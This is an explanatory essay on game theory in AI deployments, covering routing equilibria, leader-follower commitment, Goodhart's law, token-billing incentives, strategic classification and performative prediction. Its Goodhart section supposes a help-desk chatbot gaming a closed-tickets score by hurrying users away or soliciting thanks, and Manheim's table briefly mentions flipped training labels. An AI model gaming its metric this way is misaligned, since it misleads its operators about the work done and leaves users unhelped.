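# AI deployments as games: how users, platforms, developers and competitors respond to one another, and why optimising one metric can fail

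## From a single objective to an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. Economists have long used it to study auctions, price wars and bargaining. It applies to AI systems in use because people, firms and other AI systems respond to what these systems do. When an employer lets a model sort job applications, applicants rewrite their applications. When a video platform ranks clips by watch time, creators make clips that hold people longer. Developers usually give a system one quantity to raise, and the system may raise it very well while the people around it, sometimes including the firm that runs it, end up worse off.

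Drivers who read a traffic forecast may take another road, which makes the forecast wrong. Most machine learning treats the world more like the weather, which doesn't change in response to a forecast. Engineers collect data, train a model on part of it, test the model on the rest and release it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) names the assumptions behind this routine: the world does not depend on what the system does, the data after release resemble the data before it, and other agents are part of the environment that the system predicts.

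The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state and the reward. Once other parties adapt, those probabilities depend on the agent's own policy, and the right model is a Markov game, in which several agents' policies change together. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the bookings as demand. Tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. Each program does its own job flawlessly, but good performance now depends on how all of them act together.

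### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A game has players (or parties), a list of choices for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that sums up how much a player likes the result. Shrink the restaurant story to two booking agents, A and B, each working for one diner. Each can book one table, or book several and cancel the spares at the last minute. Suppose the payoffs are these, with A's first:

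| | B books one | B books several |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A books several** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives the player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B books one table, A gets 3 by booking one and 4 by booking several. If B books several, A gets 1 by booking one and 2 by booking several. Booking several is therefore A's best response either way, and B's too, because the payoffs are symmetrical. Both book several and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had booked one.

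That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the standard proof that an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. Better software does not help, since a cleverer agent would only find the best response sooner. A promise to hold back does not help either if nothing enforces it. (If the same two agents meet every Friday there is more to say, because each can punish the other next week.)

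In some games no fixed pair of choices is stable. Suppose a restaurant can phone to confirm the bookings for either the early or the late sitting, and a booking agent can hoard tables in either. The restaurant wants to phone the sitting with the hoarded tables, and the agent wants to hoard tables in the other one. Whichever sittings they choose, one of them would rather switch. The only equilibrium has each side choosing by the toss of a fair coin, because the other side could exploit any lean towards one sitting. An equilibrium is called mixed if any player randomises and pure if none does. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala recall in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium once players may randomise. Many games have several, and the theory alone does not determine which one the players will reach. This matters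 because one equilibrium can be far better for everyone than another.

### Two roads and the price of anarchy

The oldest worked answer to how bad an equilibrium can get concerns traffic, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces it to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Because drivers now use navigation apps, the question also applies to software.

Two roads lead from a suburb to a city centre. The first is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. The second is short and narrow, and its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them use it and 60 if all do. Every driver follows an app that picks the quickest route. As long as any driver is still on the first road, the second is quicker, so the app sends that driver to the second. In equilibrium, every driver takes the second road and the trip takes 60 minutes.

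Now let a planner put a share *x* of the drivers on the second road. The average journey is

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* · *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²) minutes,

which is smallest at *x* = ½, where it comes to 45. Half the drivers still need 60 minutes and the other half need 30. Nobody is slower than before. But this is no equilibrium, because each driver on the long road can see a 30-minute route next to it and will take it.

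The ratio of the two averages, 60/45 = 4/3, is this network's price of anarchy, which measures how much worse the worst equilibrium is than the best outcome a planner could impose. The loss comes from delay that drivers cause but do not bear. A driver who joins the second road spends 60*x* minutes there and also adds 60*x* minutes in total to the journeys of the drivers already on it. At the even split, that is 30 minutes of other people's time. A toll worth 30 minutes to each driver would make the two roads equally attractive at the even split, so the planner would not need to assign drivers to roads.

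Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, selfish drivers' total travel time is at most 4/3 of the minimum a planner could achieve, in any network. Pigou's two roads reach that limit. If delays can be nonlinear, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if the narrow road took 60 minutes times the tenth power of the share of drivers on it, the equilibrium would still put everyone there for 60 minutes, while a planner who moved about a fifth of them to the long road could bring the average down to roughly 17. But for delays of every shape, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than a planner's best routing would require for twice as many cars.

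Their paper also works through Braess's paradox, in which an improvement does harm. In the example, drivers choose between two routes. Each has one road that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, but the roads come in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 90 minutes. Then the city opens a free, instant link between the midpoints of the two routes. Every driver now uses both congestible roads, and each trip takes 120 minutes.

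These proofs assume that drivers know the delays exactly and that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos relax both assumptions to see how much the results change. Real cities seem to do better than the worst case. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data on the daily journeys of thousands of students in Singapore and estimated the ratio at between 1.11 and 1.22. *When is selfish routing bad?* treats this as an upper estimate.

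*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a more direct test, an experiment by Google in ten large US cities. On alternating days over six months, Google Maps steered drivers away from about a hundred congested stretches of road per city when another route took a similar time. Under 2% of trips got different directions. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% over all the roads affected, including those that took the extra cars. Because the experiment changed so few trips, and only when the alternative took a similar time, these gains don't measure the price of anarchy. They do show that choosing directions separately for each driver had kept traffic slower than it could have been. Arora and Kreidieh add that the leading navigation products do not yet use system-wide routing.

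### Moving first

A company that directs a large share of a city's traffic has more influence than a single driver, so it can set a rule and let everyone else react. Economists call this leader-follower play, or a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a course of action, anticipating that the follower will see it and choose a best response.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, has a small game in which this changes everything. One can read it as a platform that runs either a closed or an open interface, and a developer who builds an app for one or the other. The platform's payoff comes first:

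| | App for closed interface | App for open interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed interface** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Open interface** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The developer only wants the app to match the platform's interface. The platform earns one unit more from the closed interface whatever the developer does, and two units more from an open app than from a closed one, whichever interface it runs. If both choose at once, the platform runs the closed interface, the developer expects this and builds for it, and the platform gets 1. If the platform can commit to the open interface beforehand, the developer builds for that instead, and the platform gets 2, even though it has given up the option that was better for it whatever the developer did.

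An announcement alone would not have worked. Once the app exists, the platform can switch to the closed interface and collect 3, so a sensible developer would ignore the announcement. The leader's commitment has to be irreversible, and the follower has to see it. An AI platform makes such a commitment when it publishes a ranking rule and is contractually bound to keep it, but not when it keeps the rule secret and retunes it every week. A platform that simply retrains on whatever people do in response may drift to a different resting point, called performative stability, where the model still fits the data that people produce in response to it.

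The platform can do better still by committing to a lottery. Suppose it binds itself to the open interface on 51% of days, drawn at random. The developer, who has to pick one kind of app, still does slightly better with the open kind, and the platform averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the share of open days falls towards 50%. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who may commit to a lottery does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. Without lotteries the leader can do worse, as when the restaurant commits to phoning the early sitting and so shows the hoarders which sitting to book. Los Angeles International Airport applied the same logic with a program called ARMOR, which placed road checkpoints at random and helped decide the routes of dog patrols, as Letchford and colleagues describe.

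At exactly half and half the developer is indifferent, so the platform averages 2.5 only if the developer breaks the tie in its favour. If the developer builds for the closed interface instead, the platform's average falls to 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for payoffs drawn at random, the best commitment is with probability one either pure and stable or mixed and unstable, where unstable means that a small departure from the expected response can ruin it. A platform that calculates a randomised policy from a model of its users should therefore probably choose a policy slightly away from the calculated optimum.

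Leadership also has a computational advantage. A leader in a two-player game can find the best lottery quickly by solving one linear program for each of the follower's choices. Conitzer notes that nobody knew a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that one exists.

### Proxy metrics and the worker with two tasks

So far the payoffs have been given. In a real deployment, somebody has to choose a number for the system to raise. That number is nearly always a proxy metric, a stand-in for the real goal, such as clicks for interest or closed tickets for solved problems. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

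*New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes four ways that optimising one metric can fail. A help desk that scores its chatbot by closed tickets can run into all four.

- **Regressional.** The score is part quality and part luck. The version of the chatbot with the highest score in a trial was probably also a lucky one, and it disappoints later.
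- **Extremal.** Within the usual range, quicker closing goes with better service. Push the average down to ten seconds and the relation turns around, because the chatbot is now getting rid of people.
- **Causal.** Tickets that end in a thank-you tend to be solved ones. Making the chatbot ask for thanks produces more thank-yous and solves nothing.
- **Adversarial.** Another party knows the score and has its own aims. A contractor who gets a fee per closed ticket splits each complaint into three.

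The last of these needs a second party, and economists had a model for it well before anyone worried about chatbots. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants two things from a worker and can measure only one of them, for instance the number of parts the worker makes and the quality of those parts. The worker divides attention between the tasks. Write *t* for that division, *C*(*t*) for what it costs the worker and *B*(*t*) for what it brings the employer. The employer sees a signal *x* = μ(*t*) + ε, where μ(*t*) is the measurable result and ε is noise, and pays a wage α*x* + β. The worker's payoff, in money, is then

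αμ(*t*) + β − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²,

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise. Raising α, the piece rate, sharpens the incentive and also loads more luck onto the worker's pay. That much was known from models with one task.

Adding a second task changes the answer. Suppose a worker on a flat wage willingly works eight hours and finds time spent on quantity and quality equally tiring. Let the value to the employer be the hours spent on quantity times the hours spent on quality. On the flat wage, the employer asks for four hours of each and gets 4 × 4 = 16. If the employer then adds even a small piece rate for quantity, the worker spends every hour on quantity, because those hours earn extra pay and are no more tiring. Even if the worker now puts in ten hours, the employer gets 10 × 0 = 0.

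Holmstrom and Milgrom gave a general proof that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and the worker responds strongly to pay. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it for the worker's effort. The result assumes that the worker makes some effort without a bonus. If not, the employer has to use incentive pay, even though it distorts how the worker divides effort between tasks.

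Their running example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina was caught giving her classes the answers to a statewide test. This was gaming in the strict sense, because it raised the metric without raising what the metric was meant to measure. Teaching the basic skills better would have been improvement, because it would have raised both the scores and the skills.

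Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A third option is to forbid or restrict the competing activity. Splitting tasks and restricting actions are easier to apply to AI systems than a flat wage, because reinforcement learning needs some score to train on.

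### Failures that take several parties

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the Goodhart list to settings with many optimisers. Manheim defines a failure as a case in which an agent that could have done well under some circumstances acts in a way that hurts its own results, because of what other agents do, and identifies five kinds.

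| Failure | How it comes about | Manheim's example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Each party's push is harmless alone, but together they carry the system past a threshold | Fishing fleets that see only their local stock |
| Coordination failure | Parties with compatible goals burn resources competing with each other | Effort that goes into seeking grants instead of research |
| Adversarial optimisation | One party knows how another's optimiser works and steers it into cases it handles badly | Owners of power plants who time maintenance to move prices |
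| Input spoofing and filtering | One party plants false evidence or hides true evidence | Fake reviews; trades in private venues |
| Goal co-option | One party gets control of the system another relies on and alters its rewards, data or output | Flipped labels in a training set |

Accidental steering is the least intuitive of these because it can happen without ill will and with hardly any intelligence. Manheim's best example is two sellers' bots on Amazon that each set prices by a simple linear rule. Together they raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

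Manheim traces all five failures to agents working from simplified models of the world that leave out part of what other agents will do. In Pigou's example, by contrast, the drivers on the narrow road understand their situation perfectly and would make the same choice again tomorrow. The two bots followed rules that made sense only if the other's price stayed fixed, and an hour of human attention would have ended the episode. Better models of the other parties can therefore fix some of the failures Manheim describes, but not an equilibrium that is bad in itself. Manheim thinks capping how hard a system optimises can prevent accidents, but gives no defence against a party that sets out to exploit the system.

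In 2019, Manheim judged that the failures seen so far had been minimally disruptive and expected worse ones as systems grew more sophisticated. Seven years later, Trivedi and colleagues say it is already widespread for a system to meet its specification and still make things worse when it operates among other adaptive systems.

### Changing the rules: billing by the token

If the equilibrium is bad and every party is already doing its best, the remaining option is to change the rules. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. The toll on the narrow road was an example. Rules are incentive-compatible if honest or intended behaviour is each party's best response under them.

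The pricing of AI text is a clear example. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers commonly charge a fixed price per token. The provider runs the model and counts the tokens, while the customer sees only the text and the bill. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Asked for the oldest city in the world, a model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead and charge for four tokens. The customer can't detect this because the text is the same either way.

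They set this up as a game between a customer who delegates a task and a provider who carries it out. The provider's payoff is

revenue for the *reported* tokens − cost of the tokens *actually generated* − cost of preparing the report.

The provider's cost of generating an output does not depend on how many tokens it reports. At a fixed price per token, reporting more tokens therefore raises its profit as long as the longer report is cheap to prepare. Splitting tokens at random costs practically nothing, so honest reporting is not a best response.

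Competition makes this worse. Suppose a newcomer serves the same model as an honest provider at half the price per token, but reports twice as many tokens for each answer. Both earn the same amount per answer, but customers who compare price lists switch to the newcomer because its advertised price is lower.

One could make providers publish the probability the model gave to each token. If the model never uses very improbable tokens, a strange split like the one of "Damascus" may then stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. Their simple procedure splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the original tokens if it is not. On 600 real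 prompts, with a small Llama model set to fairly random output, it overcharged by up to 11.2% under a loose plausibility rule and by 0.28% under a strict one. The extra revenue more than covered the cost of the checking. Transparency therefore reduces overcharging considerably if customers can verify what the provider publishes, but it does not remove the incentive.

Another option is to audit the provider. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed a test in which a trusted outsider queries the provider repeatedly. It caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines three auditing schemes, one of them statistical, and concludes that existing audits can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee accurate bills.

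A pricing rule is additive if it gives every token a price and adds the prices up. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that an additive rule is incentive-compatible if and only if it charges by the character, meaning that each character has a price and the bill is the sum of the prices of all the characters in the text.

If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split would report the more expensive one. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore charge the same for every split of a text. One possible split is into single characters, which an additive rule prices at the sum of the character prices, so every other split must cost that sum too. Conversely, if the bill depends only on the characters, re-splitting the text doesn't change it, and the provider has no reason to lie about the split. At one unit per character,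 "Damascus" costs eight units whether the model produced it as two tokens or four.

Providers would take on some risk, because their costs, mostly energy, grow with the number of tokens, while their income would grow with the number of characters. The margin would therefore differ from one answer to the next. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest multiplying the old price per token by the average number of tokens per character, which keeps the average margin the same. In their trial with the same Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers still made a profit, depending on the provider's starting margin. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to prompts in languages other than English. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for a script that its model handles inefficiently, but this helps little with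 a language that shares its alphabet with English.

The proof assumes that prices are additive, that the provider passes on the text unchanged, and that generating costs rise in proportion to tokens. It covers only one customer and one provider, so it doesn't show what a switch would do to a market with many of each. It also requires text that the customer can see, because customers cannot count the characters of hidden reasoning. In textbook mechanism design, the party at risk of being cheated, or a regulator, writes the rules, but here the provider sets the price rule and would have to give up an advantage voluntarily. An honest provider might want to do so for the same reason that Conitzer's platform wanted to bind itself, if customers understood the value of the commitment.

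As Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, charging by the character also doesn't prevent the provider from using a simpler trick, which is to make the model wordier. Payment still depends on length, the measured task, rather than usefulness, which isn't measured.

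## Applicants and the models that screen them

Like a customer who pays by the token, a school that screens applicants acts on numbers that the other side can influence. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A model trained on past pupils would therefore give weight to the number of books at home, and parents who found this out could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce a game that later work on screening still starts from.

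### Choosing a cutoff

In this leader-follower game, the institution moves first by committing to a published rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others. An applicant with features *x* may then change them to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The applicant wants to be accepted while keeping this cost low. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for the applicant's original features, because buying books to leave in the attic, for example, doesn't make a child a better pupil.

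An applicant's best response is to change nothing if the rule already accepts them. Otherwise, it is to find the least demanding change that would get them accepted, and make it if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money required.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that applicants with 60 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.05 for each point faked, and the institution treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad. Applicants will then fake up to 20 points, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. This assumes that they know the rule and calculate exactly, which real applicants don't always do. Four cutoffs compare as follows.

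| Cutoff | Who gets in | Wrong decisions, as a share of all applicants | Average faking cost per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Everyone above 40 | 20% | 0 |
| 70 | Everyone above 50 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 80 | Everyone above 60 | None | 0.25 |
| 90 | Everyone above 70 | 10% | 0.25 |

A cutoff of 60 would be perfect if applicants didn't respond to it. When they do, the institution does best with a cutoff of 80, which only qualified applicants find worth reaching. But qualified applicants with scores between 60 and 80 then have to fake points to get a place they deserve. They lose 0.5 each on average, and they are half of the qualified, so the average loss across all qualified applicants is the 0.25 in the table.

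The total amount of faking is the same in all four rows because the applicants in the 20 points below the cutoff always fake, at an average cost of 0.5. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 80 changes this group from entirely unqualified to entirely qualified, so the institution gains accuracy by shifting the cost of faking from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

To find the right cutoff, the institution has to know what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for costs like those in the book example, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The method learns from examples of qualified and unqualified applicants, and its rule is almost as accurate as the best one possible. For costs in general the problem is intractable, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. Hardt and colleagues tested the method on spam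 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough guess at what a spammer loses by changing a message, such as by removing a malware link. It beat a standard classifier even when the guess was well off and there was only a little gaming.

### Retraining until nothing changes

An institution that doesn't know the cost of faking can retrain its model whenever the applicants change. Suppose it starts with a cutoff of 60 and later learns who was qualified. It finds a crowd of applicants at exactly 60, all of them fakers, and raises the cutoff to 61. The crowd, still mostly unqualified, moves to 61, and the institution raises the cutoff again. This continues until the cutoff reaches 70, where half the crowd is qualified. The institution stops there because, according to its data, a further rise would shut out as many qualified applicants as unqualified ones. A tenth of its decisions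 are wrong, whereas a cutoff of 80 would have produced no errors.

Any cutoff from 70 to 80 survives retraining in this way. At least half the applicants at the cutoff are qualified, and nobody has a score just below it, so no other cutoff fits the data better. Some lower cutoffs fit equally well, so this assumes the institution keeps its current rule unless another fits better. If the cutoff is above 80, the institution sees that it is rejecting qualified people with honest scores just over 60. It lowers the cutoff to 60, and the cutoff begins to rise again.

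Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this process a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank expects a customer to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the model's loss on a data point *z*. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about:

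θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* from *D*(θ_stable).

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would bring about:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* from *D*(θ).

The first definition keeps the data fixed while the institution compares models, while the second lets the data change with each model. Perdomo and colleagues show that in a screening game the optimal model is the leader-follower equilibrium, which here is the cutoff of 80. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that institutions are more likely to end up with a stable model than an optimal one because they can confirm stability from the data the model produces. They could confirm that it is optimal only if they knew how people would respond to every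 other model.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Imagine a forecast of whether a road will jam, and drivers who stay away whenever the forecast chance is a half or more. A forecast of 1 empties the road, the retrained model forecasts 0, the road jams, and the forecast goes back to 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Without any one of the conditions, retraining can go round in circles for ever. If the loss is also not too sensitive to the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, and closer the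 less people respond. The cutoff example falls outside the theorem because the number of errors jumps instead of changing smoothly, and this is how it can have a whole range of stable cutoffs.

A model that is optimal for the institution needn't be good for anyone else. A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as a case of lending. Suppose 70% of risky borrowers default when the bank forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 points, because a higher forecast raises their interest rate. Safe borrowers are the mirror image. The stable model forecasts 75% for the risky group, and 75% of them default. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and 77% default. It exaggerates the risk but still has a slightly smaller squared error, because it makes the outcomes more predictable. A bank that chose its model by squared error would therefore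 cause extra defaults among risky borrowers.

### Who pays for accuracy

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines the burden on applicants rather than the institution's errors. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any other Nash equilibrium burdens individuals less than the leader-follower equilibrium does, so the institution's advantage from moving first comes at their expense. In the example, the cutoff of 70 puts a quarter as much burden on qualified applicants as the cutoff of 80.

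The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same scores but can't afford coaching, so each extra point costs them 0.1 instead of 0.05. At a cutoff of 60, qualified applicants in both groups get in at no cost. At 70, getting in costs qualified applicants an average of 0.06 in the first group and about 0.13 in the second. At 80, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.5, but a quarter of the qualified applicants in the second group give up because getting in would cost them more than acceptance is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* shows that, in general, making a rule more robust to gaming widens the gap in cost between disadvantaged and advantaged applicants. An institution that checks only whether its decisions are accurate won't notice this, because applicants incur nearly all of the cost before it sees their applications.

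### Effort that makes applicants better

All this assumes that the extra points are fake. If applicants could gain them just as easily by learning, the first cutoff would have been right, because everyone who started above 40 would study until they reached 60 and would then be qualified.

Whether applicants lower their actual risk or only the model's forecast of it depends largely on the features the model uses. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Customers can get a cheaper policy by adding safety features, which also reduces accidents, or by choosing a different colour, which does not. If the insurer bases its forecast only on causes of claims, customers cannot lower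 the forecast without also lowering the risk.

One objection to a rule based on causes is that it throws away useful information. The number of books in a house helps to predict how a child will do, whatever the reason. Kühne and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the institution can safely add some features that are effects of the outcome, provided applicants can't manipulate them. For two common kinds of applicant objective, the larger set never does worse than the causes alone. The institution must know which features are causes and which ones people can change, or have data from several different settings to work this out.

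Even a rule with sensible features can reward the wrong activity. Suppose a school adds up exam and homework marks. An hour of study raises each mark by one point, and an hour of copying raises the homework mark by three. If both marks count equally, an hour of study earns two points and an hour of copying earns three, so pupils copy. If the exam counts more than twice as much as the homework, they study. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved more generally that if some mix of other activities would raise every mark just as much with less effort, no rule that rewards higher marks can make pupils choose the activity the school wants. If there is no such mix, some weighted sum of the marks can. So if pupils can buy both the exam answers and the homework with less effort than studying takes, the school can't get them to study by changing the weights.

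### Two employers, one model

This section has so far considered only one institution. When several employers screen the same applicants, they also affect each other, and a better model can leave every employer worse off.

Suppose two employers each hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding applicant, who is worth 1 to whoever hires them. The others are worth 0. Each employer's own recruiters spot the outstanding applicant half the time, independently of the other firm's. A vendor offers both firms the same model, which spots that person 70% of the time. If both firms make an offer, the applicant tosses a coin. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

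| | B uses its own recruiters | B uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own recruiters** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.325, 0.525 |
| **A uses the shared model** | 0.525, 0.325 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the model is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, but when both use it, each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.375 it would get if both used separate recruiters. The outstanding applicant is also worse off. At least one firm spots that applicant 75% of the time with separate recruiters, but only 70% of the time with the shared model, because a model that overlooks the applicant at one firm also does so at the other.

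Kleinberg and Raghavan call this algorithmic monoculture and prove that it can arise in a much more general model of firms that rank candidates. In this example, the trap exists only if the shared model's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, at least one firm would keep its own recruiters, and above it both firms gain from sharing. The example also assumes that human recruiters make mistakes independently. If recruiters at both firms share a prejudice against the same applicant, their judgments of that applicant already lack the variety that a shared model would remove.

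### When a good letter costs nothing

The cost of faking lets the institution separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones, so it is not pure waste. If each faked point cost 0.025 instead of 0.05, applicants would fake up to 40 points. The institution would have to raise its cutoff to 100, and qualified applicants would bear an average cost of 0.5, twice as much as before. If the cost per point were any lower, no cutoff on the scale would separate the two groups.

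In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how employers can learn about workers from signals that take weaker workers more effort to produce. Suppose a tailored cover letter takes an able worker effort worth 1 and a weaker worker effort worth 3, and raises either worker's expected earnings by 2. Only the able worker writes one, so the letter helps employers identify able workers even if they don't care about the prose. If software reduces the effort to almost zero for both, everyone sends a tailored letter and employers can no longer use it to tell applicants apart.

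Galdin and Silbert (2025) observed this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using records from Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool for writing proposals with one click.

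A language model graded each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and counted double. The other four concerned skills, experience, English and tone. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. The scale ran from 0 to 18, and the average before ChatGPT was 5.2. Click records also showed how long each worker spent reading the post and writing the proposal, only a minute and a half on average.

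Before ChatGPT, employers treated a proposal one standard deviation better than average like a price cut of about $26. They responded to tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert detected no response to general polish. This made sense because workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote better ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the last months of the data, the same difference in quality was worth about $15. Proposals from the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones that had taken longer scored lower. Proposal scores varied more than before, but a good proposal no longer predicted a well-finished job.

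Applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63. Employers also gave more weight to a worker's record. The worth of a reputation one standard deviation higher rose from about $28 to about $46.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI was also changing the work itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers choose a price and how much effort to make, effort is easier for able workers, and employers infer ability from the proposal. In the fitted model, a proposal's score has a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while everything else an employer can see about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model and let workers compete on price.

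In that simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose on price. Wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers come out almost even because lower wages make up for weaker hires, so they have little reason to pay for a repair. The market as a whole loses only about 1%, so the main effect is on who gets the work.

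The simulation completely removes the signal, which still had some value in mid-2024. This is probably closer to conditions in 2026, since writing tools have become much better and, by October 2025, every worker who paid at least $10 a month for membership had the platform's own writing tool. The average winning bid in the data fell from $113 to $108, about as much as the simulated wage, though this could have other causes. Employers in the model can't find a new way to tell workers apart, so the simulated losses are for a market that has not yet adapted.

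### A cap on papers

Employers on Freelancer.com could skip most of the applications they received, but arXiv's volunteer moderators must check every submission. arXiv is the largest repository for research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the last two of those years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

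Many of the new papers were thin, or reported only part of a study that had been split across several papers. An author gains a line on a CV from each paper and does hardly any of the work of checking it. Gault (2026), of the news site 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small share of authors take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time and that good papers can wait for days or weeks as a result. Each submission delays the others, as each arrival does in the narrow road example.

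arXiv had already tried to raise the cost of a weak submission. As Gault recounts, it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began to require newcomers to have an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI slop. From October 1, 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three in progress. A rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, so a careless submission now has a price.

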